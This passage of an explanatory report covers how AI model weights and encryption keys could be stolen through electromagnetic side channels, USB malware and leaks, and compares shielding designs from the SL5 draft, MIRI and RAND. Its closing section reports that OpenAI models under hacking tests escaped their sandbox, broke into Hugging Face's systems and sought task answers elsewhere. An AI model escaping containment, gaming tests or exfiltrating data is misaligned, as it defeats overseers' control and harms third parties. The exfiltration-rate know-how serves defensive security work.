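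At BarraCUDA's rate of six minutes per weight, extracting W would take about 191 years on one machine. Extracting B and A would take 273 days, or less than three days on 100 machines. These times are underestimates, because a real model has many such matrices and a language model's weights are harder to isolate than those in BarraCUDA's test. But extracting only B and A saves enough time to bring the computation within reach of an attacker who could never recover the full model.

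Horvath and colleagues apply this point to attacks from beside the chip as well as from a distance, and Batina and colleagues had already suggested in 2019 that networks derived from well-known ones might be easier to attack. Neither team demonstrated this, and the *Kraken* experiments did not extract any LoRA weights. Some developers also merge B and A into the original matrix before running the model, so the chip never handles the small matrices separately.

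The shortcut matters most to companies that customize an open model and run it on equipment other people can get close to. It doesn't help against a frontier developer that keeps its original weights secret, because the attacker then has to recover W too.

### Weights in use and weights at rest

Weights are in use when a chip is computing with them and at rest when they are only stored. The attacks in this section work on weights in use. A powered-off drive has no changing currents, so it emits nothing that depends on its contents. To get the weights on it, an attacker has to take or copy the drive.

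Encryption protects weights at rest, but a chip normally has to decrypt them before it can multiply by them. Mehmet Sencan, a security researcher at the nonprofit Atlas Computing, said in Gizmodo's *How to Steal an AI Model Without Actually Hacking Anything* that AI hardware "performs inference in plaintext" (inference means running a trained model). He was commenting on an attack that recovered the architecture of models on a TPU, Google's AI chip. One of the researchers behind the attack said in NC State University's announcement that its requirements include access to the device while it is running a model.

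To recover weights from a running model, the statistical method needs many measurements of the same weight with different, known inputs. Training offers little opportunity for this because it keeps changing the weights. A model that answers the public is more exposed because an attacker can send it prompts. However, it may be hard to find out which of thousands of machines is answering them and what other users' requests that machine is processing at the same time. Horvath and colleagues avoided the problem of mixed requests by filling each batch with copies of a single input when they tested whether individual weights affected the distant signal at all.

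An air gap helps here, even though it doesn't reduce the emissions. Outsiders cannot send prompts to a model on an isolated network and usually won't know what inputs it is processing, so they lack the inputs they need to calculate their predictions. An insider who is allowed to use the model can send it prompts and calculate predictions from those.

Software can also make the emissions less informative. Shuffling changes the order of the multiplications from run to run, so the attacker no longer knows which part of the signal corresponds to which weight. Masking combines the numbers with random values before the chip works on them. Both techniques come from cryptography, where the secrets are short. Batina and colleagues warn that these techniques can slow a neural network considerably, which would be expensive for a company running a large model on thousands of GPUs.

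Metal shielding doesn't slow the computation, and Horvath and colleagues write that it would stop the distant leak without masking or shuffling. The signal they measured from a meter away is at gigahertz frequencies, so it could escape a metal enclosure only through gaps, vents and cables. Shielding is much less useful against somebody who can open the server and put a probe next to the chip, where all the successful recoveries of complete layers were made.

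## Removable drives, encrypted weights and leaked keys

In most of the attacks described so far, researchers controlled both the computer and the receiver. Spies have crossed real air gaps with malware, and in every publicly analyzed case the data traveled on USB drives, not by radio. A drive can hold an entire model, so it threatens stored weights far more than a slow radio channel does. Encryption protects the weights only while the key stays secret, and a key is small enough to send over even a slow channel.

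### Stuxnet and the 17 toolsets

The best-known malware to cross an air gap is Stuxnet, which came to light in 2010. It spread partly by USB drive, reached isolated computers at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, and damaged centrifuges by changing how fast they spun. Press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has acknowledged it. Stuxnet could do this damage without sending anything back, but someone stealing model weights would also have to get them out of the isolated network.

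ESET (2021) counted 17 publicly known toolsets for attacking air-gapped networks, some built 15 years apart. All of them used USB drives to carry data across the gap, and all were for spying, although at least one could also do damage. ESET found no actual or suspected use of covert physical transmission, which includes radio emissions.

Trend Micro described how a group called Tropic Trooper used one of these toolsets, USBferry, against the isolated networks of the Taiwanese and Philippine militaries. Cybersecurity Help's *17 malicious frameworks target air-gapped networks for espionage* links another, USBStealer, to Sednit, a group that Western governments connect to Russian military intelligence.

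Most of the toolsets relied on employees unknowingly moving infected drives between an internet-connected computer and an isolated one. In rarer cases, the evidence suggested that somebody at the site handled the drive deliberately. About half of the toolsets could only bring data out, so the operators could not send new instructions once the malware was inside.

These operations stole ordinary files, which fit into the spare space on an employee's drive. A model is harder to steal this way because of its size. If an infected drive had 50 gigabytes free, it would take 20 trips to carry out one terabyte, and somebody might notice that the drive was always full. The model's size would not stop an insider who brings a large enough disk.

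### Cases since 2021

ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes a group that used two toolsets for attacking air-gapped systems within five years. ESET detected the group's tools at a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus in 2019 and 2021, and found that the group repeatedly targeted a European government organization from May 2022 to March 2024.

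*European Govt Air-Gapped Systems Breached Using Custom Malware*, a news summary from Colostate: Tech & News, lists encryption keys among the data that GoldenJackal stole, along with emails and documents. Spies inside isolated networks therefore already look for keys, and they can get them out without using radio signals.

The most recent case involves APT37, a group backed by North Korea. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes tools, discovered by the security company Zscaler in December 2025, that use removable drives to carry commands into isolated networks and stolen data out. Park doesn't name any isolated network that the tools reached, so the report is good evidence that APT37 wants to steal data from such networks, but not that it has succeeded.

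### What the record leaves out

Security companies discover much new malware through automatic reports from their products. Isolated machines send none, which ESET calls "a significant blind spot". Several of the 17 toolsets in ESET's count operated for years before anyone exposed them. ESET knows of three only from Vault 7, a collection of CIA documents that WikiLeaks published in 2017, and has never found a sample of them.

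Even a perfectly random sample of 17 would have about a 5% chance of missing radio if one operation in six used it. The real sample is not random, and it probably favors USB because attacks by drive are easier to detect. They leave files behind and often pass through a connected computer, where antivirus software can catch them, while a radio transmission goes straight to the attacker's receiver.

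This bias may be limited, because software that transmits by radio still has to get into the building, usually on a drive, and can be caught on the way. Analysts have dissected most of the 17 toolsets and reported no code that transmits by radio. ESET mentions allegations that covert transmission has been used in real attacks, but no case that anyone has publicly analyzed and confirmed.

The NSA's radio implants, such as COTTONMOUTH-I, relied on added hardware rather than an unmodified computer's emissions, but they show that at least one intelligence service thought radio was worth the effort.

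ESET advises defenders to block the methods attackers are known to use before those they have not used. This is sensible even for a company that expects attacks from the most capable states, since removable drives are a proven route and can carry much more data than radio. The company would still have to consider radio next, because its most likely attackers are also the ones most able to keep their operations out of the public record.

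### How a model reached Los Alamos

An AI company cannot ban removable drives outright, because it needs some way to move a model onto an isolated network. In May 2025, OpenAI delivered its o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, OpenAI's representatives arrived with armed security, carrying the weights in locked metal briefcases.

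The weights were for Venado, a supercomputer that Los Alamos shares with the Sandia and Lawrence Livermore national laboratories. In BG2's podcast interview *Inside OpenAI Enterprise*, a head of OpenAI's developer platform recalled that "we literally had to bring the weights of the model physically" into the machine. Visitors could not bring phones or other electronics.

The accounts differ slightly on timing. Vox writes that researchers first used the model for general science and that Venado moved to a secure network in August. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on August 28 that o3 was running on Venado and that the machine had moved to a classified network "earlier this year". Vox describes the laboratory's computers as closed off from the internet, so someone probably had to carry the model in by hand in either case.

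Neither Vox nor the laboratory mentions whether OpenAI encrypted the weights. Without encryption, only the locks and guards protected the model on the journey. A stolen briefcase would have been useless by itself if the weights were encrypted and the key traveled separately. After the delivery, OpenAI also had to rely on the laboratory to protect its copy. The interviewee said the company has little visibility into how the laboratory uses the model.

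The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out how an AI company could reach SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels. It places the most important models in Weight Enclaves, isolated subnetworks whose machines have direct access to the weights. Hardware would limit how fast data can leave an enclave over the network, and any larger transfer would have to go on encrypted physical media with suitable physical safeguards.

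The rule would be inconvenient for a company that trains one model at several sites, because the sites have to exchange large amounts of data throughout training. Thiergart and colleagues accept that such training might be infeasible under the rule. As a speculative alternative, they suggest carrying the updates between sites once a day. That would mean hundreds of deliveries a year, each of which somebody could steal or tamper with.

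Physical delivery is practical because drives are fast. At its rated speed, a USB 2.0 port could copy a one-terabyte model to a disk in about 4.6 hours, compared with 396 years for USBee's radio signal. If a courier then spends a day delivering the disk, the trip transfers data at about 93 million bits per second, more than 11 times TrojPix's peak rate.

### 32 bytes that protect a terabyte

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can read it. Stored data is often encrypted with a 256-bit key, which is 32 bytes long however large the file is. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, or about 10⁷⁷. An attacker who tried a billion billion keys per second would need about 10⁵¹ years to search half of them, so the attacker would realistically have to steal the key.

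Encryption makes a model file safe to carry because only the key then has to stay secret. A one-terabyte model is about 31 billion times as large as its 32-byte key. The key is small enough to leak quickly, since USBee can transmit it in 0.4 seconds at its top rate.

The network limits in the SL5 draft have this weakness too. Thiergart and colleagues write that the limits rest on the assumption that the models are "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary". At a limit of 25,000 bits per second, one terabyte would take about ten years to leave, but a 256-bit key could leave in a hundredth of a second. A rate limit therefore has to be combined with some other way of keeping software away from the key.

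A stolen key is worth nothing without the encrypted file, and the encrypted file is worth nothing without the key. An attacker can steal them in either order, but the owner's options depend on which goes first:

| What the attacker has | What the attacker can do | What the owner can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The key only | Nothing until the encrypted file turns up | Encrypt the weights with a new key and destroy the old copies |
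| The encrypted file only | Keep it and hope that the key leaks later | Destroy every copy of that key |
| Both | Run the model | Nothing to get the weights back |

Both remedies require the owner to notice the theft in time. A missing drive is much easier to notice than a radio transmission that lasted less than a second. An owner who doesn't suspect a theft may keep using a stolen key for years.

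Changing keys regularly protects only against copies made after the change. If somebody copied a drive last year, last year's key still opens that copy. Using a separate key for each delivery limits the damage, because a leaked key then opens only one drive. But each delivery adds a key, and the owner has to protect all of them for as long as any copy could be in the wrong hands.

A company can therefore survive the loss of a drive if it is confident in its key storage, or a leaked key if it can account for every drive. Encryption achieves very little if the company is careless about both.

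### Keeping the key inside a chip

The most direct defense against a covert channel is to put the key where ordinary software cannot read it. A hardware key store is a small protected chip, or part of a larger one, that holds the key and decrypts data that software sends it, without releasing the key. Even if a program like USBee took over the rest of the computer, it could not read the key to transmit it.

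Malware that cannot read the key might still get the hardware to decrypt the weights and then steal the result. To prevent this, Thiergart and colleagues designed a system in which each AI chip has its own key store, which the host (the ordinary computer that controls the chip) cannot access. The weights arrive encrypted, and the chip decrypts them internally and encrypts anything it sends back to the host. The chip runs only code that the company has approved and signed.

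Current hardware falls short of this. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area of the host's processor to isolate their memory and check their code, and that commercial designs are not meant to withstand physical attacks. Existing chips also cannot stop somebody from combining several permitted operations to get data out. New security features take years to develop, so a company that wants them has to involve the chip makers early.

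A key store still has side channels, because it has to compute with the key. The smart cards that researchers attacked in the 1990s were small hardware key stores. An attacker would usually have to get close to the chip, as in the weight-recovery experiments, but recovering a key takes far fewer successful guesses than recovering a model. Thiergart and colleagues require protection against tampering wherever the AI chip holds unencrypted data, and suggest that a chip could erase its secrets when it detects an attack.

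### Splitting a key between people

A key that never leaves its chip is lost when the chip fails, so the owner needs a backup. Whoever holds the backup could steal or leak it. Split custody reduces this risk by giving each person only part of what is needed to recover the key.

Cutting a 256-bit key in half would be a poor way to do this, since each person would know 128 of the bits. A better method generates a random number A, as long as the key K, and compares the two bit by bit. A second number, B, has a 1 wherever K and A differ and a 0 wherever they match. With a four-bit key:

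K = 1011, A = 0110, B = 1101

One custodian keeps A and the other keeps B. Comparing A and B in the same way gives K again. Neither custodian can learn anything about the key from one number alone, because for every possible K there is an A that would have produced the same B. Other schemes let any three of five custodians, for example, rebuild the key, so the owner can still recover it if one of them is ill or loses a share.

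Splitting the key also limits what an attacker can learn from emissions. If the shares are on two machines in different rooms, a covert channel from one of them delivers only random-looking bits. The protection ends when somebody combines the shares, because the whole key then exists in one place. That place should be the hardware key store, not the memory of an ordinary computer with a monitor and USB ports.

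The SL5 draft applies the same idea to people's actions by requiring two authorized people to approve sensitive operations, especially those involving protected models or their keys. For operations on weights, at least one must be a custodian from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. Thiergart and colleagues consider this particularly important because a private company cannot vet its employees as deeply as a government can.

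Two people can still collude. The US government guidance that the draft builds on recommends rotating these duties to make collusion harder. But rotation also means that more people serve as custodian, which gives a foreign intelligence service more people it could approach.

### Drives in storage and ports on machines

Software cannot read a drive that isn't connected to a computer. Vox describes a library of magnetic tapes at Los Alamos that holds nuclear data too sensitive to keep on an accessible network. A robotic system fetches a tape when somebody needs it. An AI company could store spare copies of its weights offline in a similar way, but it has to keep the working copy on the machines that run the model.

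Protecting weights stored offline requires records of who handles the drives. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, which would fit on a pocket-sized disk, so one missing disk could contain the whole model. Someone could also copy a disk and put it back, which an inventory would not reveal. Tamper-evident seals and a rule that two people must be present make secret copying harder, and encryption limits the damage if those measures fail.

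The usual advice is to restrict what people can plug into the machines. SecurityWeek, summarizing the defenses in ESET's review, lists disabling USB ports on isolated systems, cleaning drives before use and stopping programs from running directly from them. MITRE's *Exfiltration Over Physical Medium*, part of a public catalog of attack techniques, recommends banning removable media where the organization does not need them.

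Another recommendation is to keep isolated systems up to date. More than three-quarters of the toolsets in the 2021 review used malicious shortcuts or files that Windows can open automatically from a USB drive, and ESET counts more than ten critical shortcut-handling flaws that Microsoft fixed over ten years. An isolated machine does not receive these fixes by itself, so somebody has to bring them in, often on a drive, which is the same route these toolsets use.

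Monitoring works better for weights than for keys. MITRE suggests looking for access to large volumes of data or to sensitive files after a USB device is connected. Copying a terabyte of weights takes minutes or hours and should stand out, but copying a 32-byte key does not, unless the monitoring system is configured with the key's exact location and records every attempt to read it.

A company that receives its weights on drives needs at least one working port. It can put that port on a separate loading machine, which copies the encrypted file from the drive and passes it on. In the arrangement that Thiergart and colleagues propose, only the AI chips decrypt the weights, so the loading machine never holds the key. Malware on that machine could steal the encrypted file, but it could not leak the key through a drive or a radio signal.

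## Two designs for shielding an AI data center

Keeping keys off the loading machine protects them from a leak at its port, but the racks that run the model still emit radio waves. Two proposals from 2026 deal with these emissions differently. The draft SL5 standard relies on heavily shielded buildings and racks to keep secrets from the most capable spy agencies. MIRI's design is meant to catch a country that cheats on an AI agreement, and it allows a small leak to keep costs down. An AI company could not protect its secrets with MIRI's design alone, because even a small leak can carry a key.

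### RAND's five levels and the SL5 draft

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, to develop its five security levels. It sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, then estimated how capable each class was of each kind of attack on a model's weights. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, counts 38 kinds of attack and describes attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to sophisticated state operations.

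The institute hosts the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort to turn SL5, the highest level, into a usable standard. Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public research, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

Version 0.1 of the standard, from March 2026, covers only measures that take years to prepare, so that AI companies can still reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Shielding is one of them because it is hard to add to a finished building.

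The draft puts the most important models on a network with no outside connections. The network can span several sites, joined by encrypted links. All its equipment must be in Red Zones, which are physically hardened areas built to rules that US intelligence agencies use for rooms holding their most sensitive material.

Within this network, the Weight Enclaves hold the machines that train or run the protected models. Each enclave must fit inside a single facility. Experiments that AI models write and run themselves take place elsewhere on the network, in confined environments.

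The draft has four main measures against emissions:

- Radio shielding around each Red Zone, with no windows unless safety codes require them.
- Dedicated power conditioning, so that nobody can learn what the computers are doing from the power line.
- A ban on wireless devices, cameras and microphones. All equipment has to use cables.
- Shielded enclosures for the racks in Weight Enclaves that process the protected models. These have to meet NSA 94-106, the National Security Agency's specification for radio-shielded enclosures.

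A signal from an enclave therefore has to get through two layers of metal to leave the building, but only the rack's shield to reach a receiver inside the room. The draft's access rules also make it harder to bring a receiver in, because only the most thoroughly vetted staff can enter a Red Zone unescorted, and at least two of them must be present.

### Why a cap on the cable does not limit radio

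The draft's hardware cap on data leaving a Weight Enclave can slow only the data that passes through it. A signal radiating from a memory chip or traveling down a power cable takes another route, so the rates add:

total leak rate = rate through the capped cable + rate by radio + rate through power lines + any other channel

Suppose the cap is 25,000 bits per second. BitJabber's highest rate, measured right beside the machine, is 12 times that, so an attacker using it could still copy a one-terabyte model in less than a year. Lowering the cap to 1,000 bits per second would hardly change that. To protect the weights, the company has to reduce the radio channel's rate to about the cap. Thiergart and colleagues specify neither the cap nor how much shielding the racks need.

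A low cap also restricts what the company can do with the model. At 25,000 bits per second, an entire enclave could send only about 500 words of plain text per second. MIRI estimates that serving customers from a large group of racks takes several billion bits per second, but even a cap of one billion would let a terabyte out in a little over two hours.

The cap therefore suits a company that uses its best model internally. The draft's main example is a company close to automating its own AI research. To reduce the amount of data leaving the enclave, Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. The protected model could also send out only a high-level plan for an experiment and leave the details to less capable models outside.

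### What 100 decibels of shielding achieves

The enclosures that MIRI cites at 100 dB were designed to meet NSA 94-106. That figure applies to frequencies from 100 MHz to 10 GHz, which include the memory clock frequencies that BitJabber used.

A loss of 100 dB cuts the signal's power by a factor of 10 billion (10¹⁰). Under the inverse-square law, the same loss without a shield would require moving the receiver 100,000 (√10¹⁰) times farther away. A receiver 10 meters from a machine in such an enclosure would get as weak a signal as one 1,000 kilometers from the same machine in the open.

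How much shielding is enough depends on the secret. Suppose a radio channel is a million hertz wide and its signal is 15 times as strong as the noise when there is no shield. The Shannon–Hartley theorem then gives these limits:

| Attenuation | Highest possible rate | Time for a 256-bit key | Time for 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 million bits per second | Under a thousandth of a second | 23 days |
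| 20 dB | about 200,000 bits per second | About a thousandth of a second | 1.3 years |
| 40 dB | about 2,200 bits per second | 0.1 seconds | 117 years |
| 60 dB | about 22 bits per second | 12 seconds | about 12,000 years |
| 80 dB | about 0.2 bits per second | 20 minutes | about 1.2 million years |
| 100 dB | about 0.002 bits per second | 33 hours | about 117 million years |

In this example, 40 dB of shielding is plenty for a one-terabyte model, but even 100 dB does not, in theory, rule out the theft of a key. Real receivers fall well short of these theoretical limits, especially when the signal is millions of times weaker than the noise. Still, in the EMLoRa experiments, a signal remained readable after a simulated loss of 78 dB.

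That result leaves some shielding products with little margin. ETS-Lindgren's *Model 5261-1 Shielded Rack Enclosure* (2026) describes a full-height rack with up to 80 dB of shielding, only 2 dB more than EMLoRa tolerated. Distance would weaken the signal further, but a receiver in the same room might be close to the rack.

Thiergart and colleagues have not decided whether racks should meet the full NSA specification or a reduced one. A reduced specification could be enough for the weights alone. But the racks would also contain the AI chips' key stores, and the risk of side channels from those favors the full specification. Low-frequency magnetic fields would get through either kind of shield.

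### Openings for air, power and fiber

The metal rarely limits how well an enclosure blocks signals. By MIRI's figures, one millimeter of steel without holes would weaken an 800 MHz signal by more than 1,200 dB.

According to MIRI, a shielded AI rack needs openings for powerful airflow, heavy power cables and a large number of optical fibers, all of which need complex handling to reach 100 dB of shielding. If one vent lets out a millionth of the signal's power, the enclosure provides only 60 dB, however thick its walls are. To reach 100 dB, all the openings together have to let out less than a ten-billionth of the power.

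For air, the usual solution is a honeycomb of narrow metal tubes. A radio wave cannot travel freely down a tube narrower than about half its wavelength, and it fades along the way. For a square tube well below that width, the loss is roughly

attenuation in dB ≈ 27 × length ÷ width

A tube four times as long as it is wide therefore provides a little over 100 dB of attenuation. The tubes have to be narrower than half a wavelength, which is 1.5 centimeters at 10 billion hertz. Narrow tubes restrict airflow. The Army's shielded cipher machine of the 1940s had trouble shedding heat, and an AI rack produces far more heat. Water cooling reduces the need for air, but metal pipes and the water inside them can carry electrical signals out. MIRI suggests grounding both to the enclosure.

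A power cable run through such a tube would pick up radio signals on one side and carry them to the other, so each cable needs a filter that lets the slow alternating current through and blocks faster signals. According to MIRI, commercial TEMPEST-grade filters typically still pass signals in the kilohertz range.

That gap can be large enough to carry a model. MIRI calculates that 10,000 hertz of open bandwidth could carry 10,000 bits per second if the signal is as strong as the noise, and about 66,600 if it is 100 times as strong. In MIRI's example, the 64 power cables of a group of eight Nvidia racks could together carry between 640,000 and 4.3 million bits per second. At the higher rate, one terabyte would take about 22 days. These are theoretical limits for an attacker who uses every cable at once. The software-only attack that MIRI cites reached 1,000 bits per second by varying a processor's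 power consumption.

Optical fiber is easier to deal with because glass does not conduct electricity. A fiber can pass through a narrow metal tube without carrying a radio signal if the cable has no metal in it. But the light can carry hidden data too. Altered hardware could add a color that the monitoring equipment does not measure. MIRI's most thorough solution is to convert the light to an electrical signal and back at the enclosure's edge, using trusted equipment, so that no light from the monitored machines gets out.

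Technicians also have to open the enclosure for repairs, which removes much of its protection while the door is open. Hardware in the largest AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). A company could pause protected work in a rack before opening it, but the lost computing time would be expensive.

ETS-Lindgren already sells enclosures at the NSA 94-106 level that can hold a standard full-height rack or something larger. The difficulty is keeping that level of shielding after adding the cooling and cabling that an AI rack needs.

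### MIRI's design for policing an AI agreement

MIRI starts instead from the possibility that countries will one day agree to limit what their AI chips do, for example by banning secret training runs. Its *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes, among other rules, that developers report their AI systems during and after training and get approval before deploying them.

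To check compliance, inspectors could install taps that record the data moving in and out of groups of AI chips. The taps are useful only if nearly all the data passes through them. A government that wanted to cheat could try to send data around them by radio, sound, power cable or hidden fiber. MIRI's design is meant to close off those routes in existing data centers.

The suspected cheater owns the building and may have hidden transmitters inside the servers, which makes the technical problem harder than stopping malicious software on ordinary hardware. But MIRI also assumes a "covert adversary", meaning one that accepts monitoring and cheats only where it is unlikely to be caught. The inspectors need to catch such an adversary only once.

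The inspectors can also tolerate a small leak. At 5,000 bits per second, moving MIRI's 70-billion-weight model would take over three years, and coordinating an ordinary training run across machines would be impossible in practice. MIRI is slightly less confident that such rates would prevent someone from running a model across several groups of machines. It calls them "borderline useless" for that purpose and suggests regularly wiping the machines' memory as a further obstacle.

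The design surrounds each group of eight racks with several defenses against radio signals:

1. A sheet-metal enclosure covers at least five sides, with more metal between the racks. Cables, water and air pass through channels with at least two right-angle bends, and honeycomb mesh provides further protection.
2. Jammers inside the enclosure transmit unpredictable noise at the racks, much stronger than the racks' normal emissions.
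3. Antennas behind the jammers listen for signals that should not be there.
4. Inspectors search for hidden transmitters and check that nobody has tampered with the other defenses.

The antennas have to pick up signals despite the jamming. One option is to switch the jammer off for moments too short for the cheater to react. Another is to leave it on and subtract its noise from what the antennas receive, which works because the inspectors know exactly what the jammer is sending. MIRI cites ordinary radio equipment that suppressed such noise by 39 dB, leaving about 1/8,000 of its power.

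This method could cut the leak through power cables to tens of bits per second per cable. At 50 bits per second each, 64 cables would still leak 3,200 bits per second together, which uses up much of the tolerance.

Shielding does not always add as much protection to jamming as MIRI's formula implies, because the formula compares a weakened signal with jamming at full strength. This comparison fits a receiver in a neighboring rack, where metal blocks part of the signal while a jammer points straight at the receiver. Outside the enclosure, the metal weakens both the jamming and the signal. If a 40 dB enclosure reduces both equally, their ratio stays the same, and the shield helps only once the signal is weak compared with the background noise outside.

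For inspections, MIRI gives the chance of finding at least one altered machine in a random sample:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here p is the share of machines the cheater has altered and n is the number inspected. If 20% are altered, inspecting ten gives an 89% chance of finding one. If 1% are altered, the chance is only about 10%, and it takes about 300 inspections to reach 95%. The formula holds only if inspections never miss an altered machine, and MIRI is unsure whether inspectors could find the best-hidden devices even by taking the hardware apart.

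### What MIRI's design would cost

MIRI estimates that the materials to shield eight racks would cost $35,000 to $150,000, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks at an assumed $4 million each. The estimate comes from three weeks of research, and MIRI expects that countries would want to build a prototype and try to defeat it before relying on the design.

Power filters are probably the largest and least certain expense. Manufacturers mostly make them to order by hand, but the estimate assumes mass production for data centers worldwide. Replacing the light in every fiber would also be expensive in a data center used for the first and largest stage of training. It would take hundreds of fast transceivers per group of racks, which MIRI estimates would cost a single-digit percentage of the price of the servers. It would be cheaper to monitor the light and keep the sensors' capabilities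 secret, so that a cheater can't know what is safe to send.

The estimate leaves out guards and inspections, which could cost much more than the equipment. Destroying ten racks to search them would cost about $40 million at MIRI's price, enough to buy the materials for more than 250 groups of eight racks.

Thiergart and colleagues give no comparable cost for the SL5 draft, but it is likely to be much higher per rack because the draft calls for specially constructed buildings as well as shielded racks. MIRI thinks its defenses could go into existing data centers quickly, while the SL5 Task Force wants companies to plan shielding years ahead. Both could be right, because a rough enclosure with a jammer is much easier to add later than a room with no gaps.

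### Whether a small leak is safe for a secret

MIRI does not present its design as a way to protect secrets, and it contrasts its approach with ordinary security, where a single breach can mean defeat. Even so, an AI company might be tempted by defenses that cost less than 1% of its hardware. At 5,000 bits per second, an attacker could collect the following:

| What leaks | Time at 5,000 bits per second |
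|---|---|
| A 256-bit key | 0.05 seconds |
| LoRA weights for one large matrix (65,536 weights of 16 bits) | 3.5 minutes |
| A million words of research notes | Under 3 hours |
| A model with 7 billion weights of 4 bits | 65 days |
| A model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits | 3.5 years |
| A one-terabyte model | 51 years |

MIRI's tolerance is adequate for protecting the largest models but little else. Algorithms and ideas would easily fit through this channel. The SL5 draft covers research and software that could help a rival build a similar model, so it has to protect many secrets that would leak under MIRI's tolerance.

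Even a large model is not completely safe. At 5,000 bits per second, an attacker could leak about 20 gigabytes of the model's answers in a year, or roughly 5 billion tokens of plain text, and use them to train an imitation. For this reason, Thiergart and colleagues list a protected model's outputs among the assets to defend. The imitation might be much weaker than the original, but the attacker would not need to wait 51 years for it.

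The threat model also transfers poorly. A government caught violating an agreement loses much of what it hoped to gain, whereas a spy caught after sending a key still has the key, although the company may have time to replace it.

Random inspections are also less useful against spies than against large-scale cheating, which probably requires many altered machines. Stealing a key may require only one. If one of 1,000 racks contains a hidden transmitter, inspecting ten at random gives a 1% chance of finding it.

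A company could still use parts of MIRI's design. The sensors would help it notice unexpected signals, and jamming inside a shielded room would make a hidden transmitter less effective. Even with both, a leak of a few thousand bits per second would be unacceptable on a machine where software can read keys. The strongest shielding is easiest to build around backup keys, which can sit in a small box that needs little power or cooling. The keys inside working AI chips have to stay in the racks, where shielding is much harder.

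### RAND's secure inference data centers

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a third approach, a data center that would only run trained models, with fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. It would divide its computers into separate parts connected by data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. Engineers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that the most critical components behave as specified.

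Like the SL5 draft's cap, a data diode controls only the data sent over its cable. Fixed software does help against covert channels, because it gives an attacker fewer chances to install a transmitting program. It does not prevent side channels, since approved software also makes the chips radiate.

Comer, who works at RAND, and Young made similar choices in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026), a study of how to protect an AI data center from attack by a state. They chose fixed software, no networking, few people on site and a system that can tolerate delays, and they concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside". Removing functions also means fewer cables through the shield and fewer reasons to open the door.

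RAND considers it possible to build such data centers today with proven technology. The SL5 draft gives a less optimistic assessment of its own requirements, because current AI chips lack some of the security features it calls for. The assessments differ partly because the facilities do different work. Training and research need constantly changing code, while a data center that only answers questions can keep its software unchanged. RAND recommends its design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but acknowledges that the restrictions make it unsuitable for general use.

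### What is required and what AI companies have disclosed

All three designs are still proposals. In the United States, rules on emissions mainly concern classified information. NIST's general catalog of security controls also covers emissions, but under the control that the SL5 draft builds on, organizations must follow national policies based on the category or classification of their information. A private company's weights are not normally classified. The copy of OpenAI's o3 on a classified network at Los Alamos may therefore face stricter emissions rules than the company's own copies.

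The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared widely used security standards with the needs of data centers that train frontier models. It found that, outside classified settings, data center standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on emissions. Companies have to treat their AI data centers like ordinary ones or improvise.

The position in Europe seems similar. APC Technology Group's *Electromagnetic security a critical requirement for modern data centres* finds no specific mention of radio shielding in the European Union's NIS2 cybersecurity directive and no performance criteria for it in guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Under the international standard ISO 27001, a company decides what it needs through its own risk assessment. APC sells shielding, so it has an interest in pointing out these gaps, but its findings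 match the American analysis.

NIST's draft for AI data centers, SP 800-239 (Guo and Tomlinson), does not discuss electromagnetic emissions, and it leaves the building and its perimeter to a related project. It does mention side channels between customers who share hardware, and it notes that some high-security data centers can limit the rate of data through their gateways, much like the cap in the SL5 draft. Public comments on SP 800-239 closed in September 2026. Companies outside government can choose whether to follow NIST's publications.

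Several groups want stronger rules. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends a dedicated standard for AI data centers and public funding to make AI chips leak less. It describes today's AI hardware as "likely poorly defended" against side channels, and notes that secret chip designs make the problem hard for independent researchers to study. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls for federal baselines for cybersecurity and physical security.

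The SL5 draft thanks OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief, among others, but notes that the people it thanks do not necessarily agree with everything in it. Their involvement in the discussion does not show whether either company shields its racks. The Institute for Security and Technology says that current best practices at frontier AI companies fall short of SL5, but it does not single out emissions.

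RAND accepts that companies cannot responsibly publish everything about their threat models and defenses, but argues that outsiders still need a shared understanding of how well those defenses work. Shielding is easier to check than many other measures because an inspector can put a transmitter inside an enclosure and measure how much of the signal escapes, without seeing the model or its keys. The SL5 draft would let a company's own security chief certify its facilities. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether that provides enough assurance compared with government accreditation.

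## Sandboxed evaluation and the OpenAI incident of July 2026

The shielding designs are meant mainly to stop human adversaries, but an AI model might also try to send data out of its test environment. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. They did this over a network, so the incident is evidence about software boundaries, not air gaps. A model acting alone might be able to write the software for a radio channel, but it would have trouble arranging for someone to receive the signal.

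### What happened in July

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks that require a model to find and exploit a flaw in software. OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards to see the models' full abilities. The tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Agents (copies of a model that act on their own using software tools) got stuck on these tasks and looked for the answers elsewhere.

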